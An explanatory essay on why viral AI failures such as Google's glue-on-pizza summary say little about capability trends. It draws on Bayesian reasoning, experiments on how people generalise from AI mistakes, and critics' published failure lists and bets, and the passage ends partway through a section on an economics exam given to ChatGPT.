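# Why striking public failures of AI models mislead forecasts of capability trends

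## What a single failure can show about a trend

A viral failure is a mistake by an AI system that spreads widely because it is surprising or funny. One of the best-known examples came in May 2024, when Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for all users in the United States. Some people who searched for how to make cheese stick to pizza got a summary suggesting non-toxic glue. Another summary stated that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported both, and the screenshots circulated for days.

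Many readers conclude from mistakes of this kind that progress has stalled or that powerful AI is far off. Judging that inference requires a few terms that people often run together in everyday talk. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone uses it well. *Reliability* is how consistently the model does what it is capable of doing. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a *capability trend* is how fast the abilities of successive frontier models change. Researchers track the trend mostly with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also use the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cautions in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the well-known graph of this measure covers only software tasks.

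Models also have a *jagged capability profile*, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses do not follow what people find hard or easy. We could infer that an adult who recommended glue on pizza would probably be incompetent at many other things, but the same inference is much less reliable for a language model. Experimenters have measured how readily people assume that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI, an assumption called *human projection*.

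### One mistake, three claims

The weakest claim the glue answer can support is that the system made an error in this case. At least some of the screenshots show real errors. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* independently confirmed the rock-eating advice, but noted that many of the most viral images were fake.

Marcus drew a larger conclusion, that current models lack some ability, in an article from The Verge that beSpacific excerpted. In his view, getting a system to 80% correct is fairly easy because it only requires approximating a large amount of human data, but the last 20% requires reasoning about whether a statement is plausible and its source legitimate.

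The largest claim drawn from a single failure is that progress is slowing or has reversed. In *Why ‘artificial intelligence’ keeps getting dumber*, Orlowski (2024) starts with the rocks example, moves to a model with "no underlying concept of numbers", and ends with models that decay as they train on one another's output. For that last step, Orlowski cites separate research on models trained on machine-made text. That research might or might not support a forecast of decline, but the rocks example adds no evidence either way.

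A single failure is evidence of how capable a model is at one date, but a forecast needs a rate of change. Suppose two systems both get 20% of a set of questions wrong today, but a year ago the first got 22% wrong and the second 60%. Their users would be posting equally embarrassing screenshots this week, yet forecasts of their error rates next year should be very different. The current error rate still matters because it shows how much room is left for improvement. If it stays the same through several generations of models, the rate of change is zero, but establishing that takes several comparable measurements, and a screenshot is one at most.

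Some people at the time did argue for a slowdown with the right type of evidence. Pethokoukis (2024), in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?*, discusses a Wall Street Journal column in which Christopher Mims argued that companies had already trained on most of the available internet and that the best models were converging on similar test scores. Both points concern the speed of progress, but they can still mislead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* observes that gains on a benchmark must slow as scores approach the 100% maximum. Still, unlike an argument from the glue failure, an argument like Mims's can be checked against later data.

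### Why successes and failures weigh differently

In July 2020, weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 to early users, the writer Gwern (2020) reminded them that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the vast majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine".

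A single failure is weaker evidence about what a model can do than a single success, partly as a matter of logic. One good example establishes that a model can do a task, because only one way of asking has to work, whereas showing that it can't do the task means showing that every reasonable way of asking fails.

A language model's settings alone can make it repeat an error. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which one it chooses. At temperature zero, it always chooses the most probable continuation at each step. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that, with an unlucky prompt, GPT-3 at temperature zero returns the same wrong answer every time, even if sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always give the right one. Seeing such a failure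 ten times therefore provides no more evidence than seeing it once.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (an underlying capacity) from performance (what someone does with it on a given occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety, and another who passes by cheating. According to the paper, language model researchers worry almost exclusively about cases like the second. But models can also fail at tasks despite having the underlying ability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can contain grammatical information that the model fails to use when asked about grammar. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) adds that the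 incidental demands of a test, such as an awkward question format, hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. A small model's failure is therefore a poor guide to what frontier models can do, both because the small model has less ability and because the test hides more of the ability it has.

A public failure can also reflect the product around the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates the trained model from the deployed system, which adds instructions, search tools, filters and sampling settings. The glue answer came from such a system. *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about the episode, explains that the feature is supposed to show only information backed by top web results, and that in this case it drew on sarcastic or trolling posts in a discussion forum. Telling a joke from advice is an ability too, and the system did not display it, but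 this is a finding about one product in one month. It does not establish whether the best models of May 2024 could recognise the joke, which could have been tested by showing them the forum post and asking.

A success is evidence of a capability only if the test rules out other explanations. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* records GPT-3 answering absurd questions by saying that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. A user then wrote a prompt that offered "Yo be real" as the reply to nonsense, which seemed to fix the problem. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version of the prompt that also allowed "I don't know", and reported every question asked with it instead of a selection. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many quite easy ones. Identifying nonsense also requires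 recognizing meaningful questions, so the first demonstration had shown less than it seemed to. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the general point that high accuracy does not establish competence if a shallow shortcut could explain the score.

### How many mistakes a very accurate system makes

Suppose people ask AI systems a billion simple questions a day, and the systems get 1% of them wrong, or 10 million. If the error rate then falls a hundredfold, to 0.01%, they still give 100,000 wrong answers a day. If one in ten thousand wrong answers is funny enough to spread, the number of viral failures falls from 1,000 a day to ten, which is still enough to fill people's feeds.

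*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. With that growth, a system that halved its error rate over the year would still make nearly three times as many errors a day at the end of the year as at the start.

A large number of errors can obscure a falling error rate. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 article reprinted from The New York Times, describes a test by the startup Oumi, which ran 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% the following February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The article also reports that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million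 an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, so the estimate seems to be based on the assumptions that every search gets an AI summary and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test. Google objected that the test contains errors and does not resemble what people look up.

The OECD's international register of AI incidents then listed the same study as *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026). The entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, gives the error rate as "about 9-15%". Those two figures were measured four months apart, so the summary presents a fall of two-fifths as uncertainty about a single rate.

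Beyond sheer volume, selection also affects which failures the public sees. The BBC remarked that nobody knew how many searches the tool got right, "because they're less funny to share on social media". Eldering's *Laughing at AI Won't Stop What's Coming* (2026) describes "AI Fails" as a popular genre of internet entertainment. People also look for failures. Google said that practically no one had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that some of the new searches it saw appeared designed to produce errors. Most ordinary failures are never shared. In the conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, users gave no sign of noticing 79% of failures.

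### What a viral failure does to the odds

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if progress has stalled ÷ probability of the evidence if progress continues)

Someone who initially puts the chance that progress has stalled at 30% has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A viral failure is nearly certain in any given month whether or not progress has stalled. If the probability is 99.9% in a stall and 99% otherwise, seeing such a failure multiplies the odds by 1.009, to 0.432, which raises the chance of a stall from 30% to 30.2%. The table compares this with two other observations, also using invented probabilities.

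| Observation | Probability in a stall | Probability if progress continues | Chance of a stall, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one viral failure this month | 99.9% | 99% | 30.2% |
| No viral failure this month | 0.1% | 1% | 4.1% |
| A new frontier model does no better than the last on fresh, randomly sampled questions | 60% | 10% | 72% |

More examples add little. Ten such months in a row, even if each counted as independent evidence, would raise the estimate from 30% to about 32%. The exact figures also matter little. If the 99% were 90%, one month's viral failure would still raise the estimate only to 32%. But the result does depend on viral failures remaining common while models improve. There is reason to expect this, because even a low error rate produces many failures across a billion questions. If AI systems became so reliable that funny mistakes were rare, the next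 one would deserve more attention.

Headlines about a slowdown have some of the same weakness. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* reports that OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, with large gains on very hard benchmarks, and that the next day the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg all ran headlines suggesting that progress was slowing.

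### When a failure is informative

The observation in the table's last row changes the estimate because it would be surprising if progress continued. A failure is nearly as surprising when it meets three conditions. First, it comes from a frontier model used well, which rules out an old model or a bad prompt as the explanation. Second, it turned up in a sample from a defined set of tasks instead of being picked for effect, so there is a failure rate to compare. Third, it recurs in new variants of the task across model generations.

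Companies patch famous mistakes, so checking whether a system still has the underlying problem requires new questions with the same structure as the one that exposed it. *Too much glue on the pizza and gasoline in the spaghetti*, from heise online, reported that Google was apparently deleting the ridiculed results by hand. After that, asking the original question again would only show whether the patch worked.

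Potts and Sudhof used a similar design. They drew 100,000 conversations at random from a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024, had an AI model label them, and found some kind of failure in 63%. They then gave 2,000 of the single-question prompts to four newer models. Failures dropped substantially, which would not be expected if progress had stalled, but most of the remaining failures were still ones that users would be unlikely to flag. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the prompts were two years old and an AI model assigned the labels. The comparison is still worth running because it could have shown no improvement.

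Selected successes mislead in the same way. Suppose a system completes an impressive task once in a hundred tries. A company that makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success to film. The film would show that the system can do the task, but almost nothing about how reliably it does so. A viewer who took the film as typical would overestimate the system, just as someone who took the glue example as typical would underestimate one.

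For any particular failure, then, there are five things to find out. The glue episode serves as a first trial.

- *Which model was it?* A customised language model inside a free search product, which is weak evidence about the best models of May 2024.
- *How did people choose the example?* For laughs, out of an enormous number of searches. Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, but "violation" there means harmful or obscene content, a much narrower category than error.
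- *What caused the error?* For the glue, forum sarcasm. For the rocks, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, on a subject that almost no serious page discusses.
- *What did people infer?* Anything from a bad product launch to the decline of the whole technology.
- *What happened next?* Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. Three weeks after the first screenshots, Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, still found glue to be a persistent recommendation. In Oumi's later tests the answers became more accurate between October and February, while the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

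## Experiments on how people generalise from an AI's mistakes

In *Human Learning about AI*, the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) coined the term "human projection" and tested how much it shapes people's judgements of AI. They first modelled how people infer ability from a single success or failure, then ran two laboratory experiments on school mathematics and a field test with a parenting chatbot.

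### Why an easy mistake counts so heavily

The first part of the theory, the *ability model*, describes how people judge one another. It assumes that each agent has a single level of ability in a subject and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing a task is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and solving a task is stronger evidence of high ability when it is hard. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions when they turn pupils' answers into scores.

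The second part is the projection. An observer knows how hard a task is for people but has only a vague idea of how hard it is for an AI, and so blends the two:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

An observer with λ = 0 does not project, while one with λ = 1 assumes that exactly the same things are hard for the AI as for people.

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, then watches it fail one easy task. If the agent is a person, a strong one might fail such a task 1% of the time and a weak one 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies the even odds by 1/20, which leaves about a 5% chance that the person is strong. Now suppose the agent is an AI whose errors are unrelated to how hard people find a task. A strong one fails 18% of tasks, whether easy or hard, and a weak one fails 40%. The same failure multiplies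 the odds by 18/40, so the chance that the AI is strong falls only to 31%. An observer who applied the human failure rates to this AI would be far too pessimistic about its ability.

Projection also distorts what people learn from successes. The table adds a hard task, which a strong person fails 50% of the time and a weak person 90% of the time. All these rates are invented for illustration.

| What the observer sees | Chance of "strong" if the agent is a person | Chance of "strong" if the agent is this AI |
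|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 5% | 31% |
| Fails a hard task | 36% | 31% |
| Solves an easy task | 55% | 58% |
| Solves a hard task | 83% | 58% |

Someone who projects is therefore too impressed when the AI solves a hard task, and too discouraged when it fails an easy one.

Even 31% is too low for a viral failure, because it assumes a randomly chosen task. A user who asks 30 questions and posts one wrong answer will have one to post 99.7% of the time even if the AI is strong, so the post leaves the chance that the AI is strong at almost exactly 50%.

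### What people expected of ChatGPT

Projection misleads only if an AI's errors don't follow what humans find difficult. To find a case where they don't, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions, from fourth grade to high school level, from an international school mathematics test. They gave each question to about 40 adults and measured its difficulty as the share who got it wrong. Then they asked the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, each question once.

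ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, against 67% for the adults, but its accuracy did not correlate with how difficult people found the questions. It missed roughly one in five at every level of difficulty, including questions that almost every adult solved. None of the human test-takers showed this pattern. The result comes from an old model, and the economists present it as an example of a mismatch, not as a general law about AI. It does not establish where 2026's frontier models make errors.

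In the belief experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant tried to solve ten of the questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates.

On average, participants put ChatGPT's chance of success at 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when its actual success rate did not change with difficulty. Expectations fell about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a person. The slopes nearly matched, though, when Dreyfuss and Raux compared the ChatGPT group with only the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person. Participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

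The next step most resembles what happens when a mistake goes viral. Participants estimated the chance of success on a hard question, saw one result on a different question, and then revised their estimate. As the ability model predicts, a failure on an easy question lowered their estimates more than a failure on a hard one, but the effect was modest. The fitted slope implies that a typical easy failure lowered estimates for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a typical hard failure did, compared with about 11 for a person. Difficulty mattered more than twice as much after successes as after failures.

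So the average participant did project, but much less strongly than the observer in the worked example who uses the human figures unchanged. Dreyfuss and Raux also decline to call projection a bias, since human performance is a familiar starting point for someone who knows little about how an AI works. How badly projection misleads people depends on how closely the AI's errors follow human difficulty.

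### How far one answer changes people's minds

A mistake about pizza can distort people's view of AI in general only if they carry it over to other subjects, and for single questions they mostly don't. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and asked again. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks covering school subjects, law, business and puzzles.

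In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. For example, most people see a correct answer about a television sitcom as irrelevant to arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change beliefs and sampled those more heavily. The resulting 18,972 judgements are good evidence of which pairs change beliefs, but they overstate how often beliefs change.

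Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more than right ones did. For random pairs of questions, the trained model predicted a 46% chance that people would update their beliefs after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one. In one example, which closely fits the ability model, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would make people doubt the chemistry answer too.

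Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. If a user relies on a model only when at least 50% confident that it will be right, people's expectations fitted GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, best. But the expectations fitted GPT-4 worst if the user requires 99% confidence because mistakes would be very harmful. After seeing a large model answer one question correctly, people became too confident that it would answer the next one correctly. Llama-2 70B, for instance, worked out an economic quantity and then failed a basic arithmetic problem.

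This overconfidence is the opposite of what a viral failure might cause, but the mechanism is the same, because in both cases people expect an AI's abilities to go together as they do in humans. The evidence for the overconfidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Under the strictest standard, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expectations were also the trained model's estimates of what people would believe, rather than the beliefs of people who had watched GPT-4 at work.

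People seem to generalise their beliefs more widely after longer exposure. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they guessed their own score and that of a partner, either a person or an AI. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic.

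Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. The researchers used item response theory to estimate how strongly participants thought a partner's abilities on the four topics were correlated. Participants recognised that an AI could be better at one topic than another, but they expected its abilities to be much more highly correlated than a person's, even after feedback to the contrary.

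Participants with a weak AI partner carried a bad impression of it from one topic to another. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though the AI had done better in mathematics and video games than they had, on average, first guessed.

This result probably differs from the earlier finding that most pairs of questions produce no update because Vafa and colleagues showed participants one answer from an unnamed model, while Kelly and colleagues gave participants repeated scores for a single partner. Someone who sees one absurd answer about pizza may conclude only that the AI is bad at questions about pizza. Someone who sees a new absurd answer in their feed every week is closer to the position of Kelly and colleagues' participants, except that they don't see the successes.

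### From beliefs to use

People distrusted machines that made visible mistakes before there were chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that used simple statistical formulas. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and used business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Before making the forecasts that counted towards a bonus, some participants watched the formula make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the formula's forecasts or their own.

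The formula was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. In one task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the formula's. Yet participants who had watched the formula make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, since watching it meant seeing it err. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the formula outperform the human. In three of four comparisons, even those who had seen this chose the formula significantly less often than people who had never seen its forecasts. Seeing the human make errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

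Algorithm aversion means that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Human projection means that people lose more confidence in an AI when it fails at an easy task than at a hard one. A viral failure could trigger both, but they call for different remedies. Telling people which errors are typical for an AI might reduce projection. It may not reduce aversion, since participants in the 2015 studies had already seen the formula's track record and were still not persuaded to trust it.

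Projection can also make people use an AI too much. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions each. Each time, they saw a mathematics question, chose a person or an AI to answer it, and learned whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the grade-school questions and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the grade-school questions to people and the high-school ones to the AI.

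According to the economists' model, someone who projects fully never settles on that policy. Such a person reasons that if the AI beats people on the hard questions, it must be more able, and so must be better at the easy ones too. To vary how much participants projected, the economists introduced the AI to half of them as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed. They described it to the other half as a black box. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave every question to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

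The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so those percentages are rough. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box description also reduced over-adoption but did not make the best policy more common. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which questions people find hard, so they told the second sample the school level of each question set. The evidence that the description makes the best policy more common therefore comes only from the smaller, revised experiment.

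The researchers had also set the success rates to make over-adoption likely, so the experiment is not evidence that people usually overrate AI. At those rates, the best policy yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone. Rejecting the AI altogether would therefore have lost 4.3 correct answers, more than three times the 1.2 lost by overusing it. Rejection is also harder to correct, because a person who stops using an AI stops seeing how it performs. In the model, refusing to adopt is a stable outcome however good the AI is.

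The field test looked at how strange an error was rather than how easy the task was. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are mostly good answers to the wrong question. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or compare brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

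Dreyfuss and Raux found five such pairs in real conversations, in which parents rated both answers equally useless. They then recruited 905 current or expecting parents, who all read the same three helpful conversations followed by two failures. One group saw reasonable failures and the other saw bizarre ones. The bizarre failures reduced parents' estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of the parents who saw bizarre failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the bizarre-failure group had used it, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but those percentages represent only about six and 15 people.

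This result is more relevant to viral failures than the mathematics experiments are, because the parents were reacting to absurdity itself, with usefulness held constant. It also shows that the size of the penalty depends on the kind of mistake. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, a 2026 study, suggests something similar for robots. People marked a robot down notably for slips and lapses, where it botched or forgot a step. They were more lenient overall when it carried out the wrong plan, which some took as a sign of capability.

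### When easy mistakes made little difference

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that people pay less for a tool that fails at simple things than for one that fails equally often at complicated things. The researchers had predicted this difference, which should appear if projection strongly governs behaviour.

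The 577 participants, all US adults, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five wrong, depending on the group, and the errors were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The bidding rules made it in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

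More errors reduced use of the tool, with the average bid falling from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and those who saw errors on hard diagrams bid 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap did not grow when the tool made several errors.

This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because the researchers had planned the sample to detect a gap of about 5 cents. The standard error was about a cent, so the true gap could still be 2 or 3 cents, the same as the drop caused by two additional errors.

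Participants also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment. Their ratings fell slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones. Because the statements concern AI in general rather than the diagram tool, they are arguably closer to what a viral failure might affect. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but people who do so more often did not.

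Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI being much better at some tasks than others if they can learn which ones. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people rely on it easily. In their experiment the pattern was easy to spot, because all the errors were at one end of the range and participants had ten results, an error rate and a summary before bidding. People who see a screenshot have only one result and no error rate, which may be why the parents in the Dewey test, who saw only five conversations, reacted more strongly. This is a guess, because no experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

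### From present performance to forecasts

All these experiments measure what people believe about a current system, or whether they want to use it. A forecaster can misjudge either the present level of capability or its rate of improvement, and the two errors have very different consequences. Suppose frontier models can complete tasks that take a person four hours, and this length doubles every six months. It would reach 32 hours after three doublings, or 18 months.

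An observer who has seen an absurd failure might underestimate the present level, putting it at one hour, but still know the pace. That observer would think five doublings are needed and forecast 30 months, which is a year too late. Another observer might know the present level but conclude that each doubling now takes two years, and so forecast six years. The experiments give some reason to expect the first error but no evidence about the second, which people make when they take a funny mistake as a sign that progress has stalled.

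Theorists have modelled the effects of misjudging an improving AI. In an extension of their model, Dreyfuss and Raux let the AI improve over time and find that projection first delays its adoption, then leads people to use it even for tasks that humans do better. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse workers who choose how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI. Workers who underrate the AI gain from larger models more slowly than they could. Those who overrate it may reduce their effort so much that a larger model lowers their total output. Both analyses assume the misjudgement instead of testing whether failures cause it.

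Experiments that measure forecasts after exposure to AI failures are hard to find. The questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks after an AI agent fails, which again measures willingness to use AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is more relevant to views about the future. AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading, and the readings did not significantly change their answers. But the readings were not examples of AI failures, and experts may be harder to sway than the public.

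Researchers could test without much difficulty whether viral failures lower people's forecasts of AI progress. They could randomly assign people to three groups, showing the first a viral failure, the second the same failure with the system's error rate, and the third neither. Everyone would then forecast the best score on a named benchmark a year later. If the first group gave lower forecasts than the third, the failure would have lowered expectations of progress. If the second group's forecasts were not also lower than the third's, the missing error rate would be a large part of the reason. The actual score would show which group's forecasts were most accurate.

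## Critics' lists of mistakes and the bets made on them

A list of mistakes can support a broader claim than a single screenshot because it can show a model failing at many kinds of task. Gary Marcus has published some of the best-known lists, often with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. When later models answered many of the same prompts correctly, Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed about what the original failures had shown. Alexander and others made bets on whether particular failures would last.

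### Old prompts on newer models

In January 2020, Marcus published a set of sentence openings that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had completed absurdly. That August, after GPT-3 came out, Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, reported the same kinds of failures and concluded that the fundamental flaws remained. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts.

In June 2022, Alexander tried 15 of the failed prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. The table shows seven of these prompts, shortened, with the answers Alexander printed in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

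| Prompt | Earlier answer | Answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies are on a table and someone adds another. How many are there? | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| Someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent... | English (GPT-2) | German |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving... | Six to eight drops of beer (GPT-2) | A third of a litre of water |
| A thirsty person has cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. | The person drinks it and dies (GPT-3) | The person takes a sip to check the taste |
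| A dining table is too wide for the doorway. | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Take the legs off the table |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean. | Wear the bathing suit to court (GPT-3) | Wear it, though it is not normal court attire, and explain |
| Penny says not to buy Jack a top, because he has one. | "He will get a top" (GPT-3) | "He will like a bottom" |

Alexander counted five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures as fixed, depending on how strictly one marks, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 failures, with half a point for the lawyer, for a total of 9.5 to 11.5 out of 15. He described a cycle in which a critic says that some trivial task requires true intelligence, a bigger model does the task a year or two later, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. Alexander argued that none of these examples was evidence that language models couldn't match human intelligence,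 but he didn't claim to have shown that they could.

Davis found a flaw in the method, and Marcus passed it on the next day in a note to *What does it mean when an AI fails?* Alexander had rerun only prompts that the older models got wrong, so he could not have noticed if newer models failed prompts that the older ones got right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and chance decides which 60. Someone who reruns only the 40 failures on the same model will see it get about 24 right, and may conclude that it has improved a lot. If they rerun all 100, the score will stay near 60, because the model will now fail about 24 of the questions it got right before.

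Davis reran all of the about 150 examples that he and Marcus had used. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some of GPT-3's mistakes, but it also got some questions wrong that GPT-3 had answered correctly. The overall gain was much smaller than Alexander's tally suggested. Even so, Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

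### The bet on images

Alexander had rerun the prompts to explain why he was willing to bet on image generators. He had earlier tried to design stained-glass windows with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which kept mixing up the elements of a scene. He had predicted that a few months of more research would probably solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor disagreed, and thought the main problem was that the model didn't understand what a description means, and that truly fixing this would be as hard as building human-level AI.

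Alexander and his opponent bet $100 on whether AI models could draw five described scenes, one of them a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would get ten attempts at each scene. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best model got every detail right in at least three of the five.

In September 2022, three months into the bet, Alexander claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that this was premature. Some details were debatable, and the pictures showed robots instead of people because Imagen did not generate humans. Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms, and Alexander announced in July that he had won.

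Vitor was wrong about how hard the problem was, but Alexander's original guess of a few months was also far too optimistic. The five descriptions had been public for almost three years when GPT-4o drew them, so unpublished scenes would have made a cleaner test.

### Why published failures disappear

One reason is that models get larger. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A larger model trained on more text can learn facts and patterns that a smaller one misses. For example, when asked which language people speak in Mykonos, GPT-2 answered "Creole" and the 2022 model answered "Greek".

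Another reason is that companies began to train models to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 only continued text. When Marcus and Davis wrote that their clothes were still at the dry cleaner's and asked where the clothes were, it added "I have a lot of clothes." That could be the next line of a story, but it doesn't answer the question. The version Alexander used, which Marcus identifies as InstructGPT, had extra training in doing what users ask, and it answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. Alexander's post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, credits size for the improvement, but his second set of prompts can't separate the effect of size from that of the extra training.

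The third possibility is contamination, meaning that test questions ended up in the training data. Critics publish their prompts on the web, often with an explanation of the right answer, and AI companies train on text from the web. A later model may therefore have learned only the answer to that one prompt. Marcus raised this in his reply and pointed out that outsiders couldn't check, because the companies keep their training data secret. Alexander had tried a similar prompt alongside each original and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. But he did not publish the similar prompts or their scores, so readers can't judge how close they were to the originals.

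To find out why scores on a critic's published prompts have improved, researchers need to test models on new prompts of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 40% of both the published and new prompts right, and its successor gets 90% of the published ones right. If the successor also gets 85% of the new ones right, it has become better at the task, but if it gets only 42% right, it has mostly learned the published answers. New prompts are also needed to separate the effects of model size and instruction training. Even if researchers compare models that differ in only one of these, they could mistake memorised answers to published prompts for its effect.

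In 2023, Jessica Taylor considered a prompt that asked for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appeared twice in a row and exactly two appeared three times in a row. Taylor predicted that models might solve this exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail at a close variant that is easy for people. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked the forecast as false and admitted to underestimating progress, especially from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Taylor gives no test results for the variants, so marking the forecast false was an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

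### Caplan's examination

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, tested contamination more directly, though that was not his original aim. After a colleague told him that AI could already outperform most economics students, Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, expecting a C-minus. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* on 9 January 2023. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts were picking out the best AI output.

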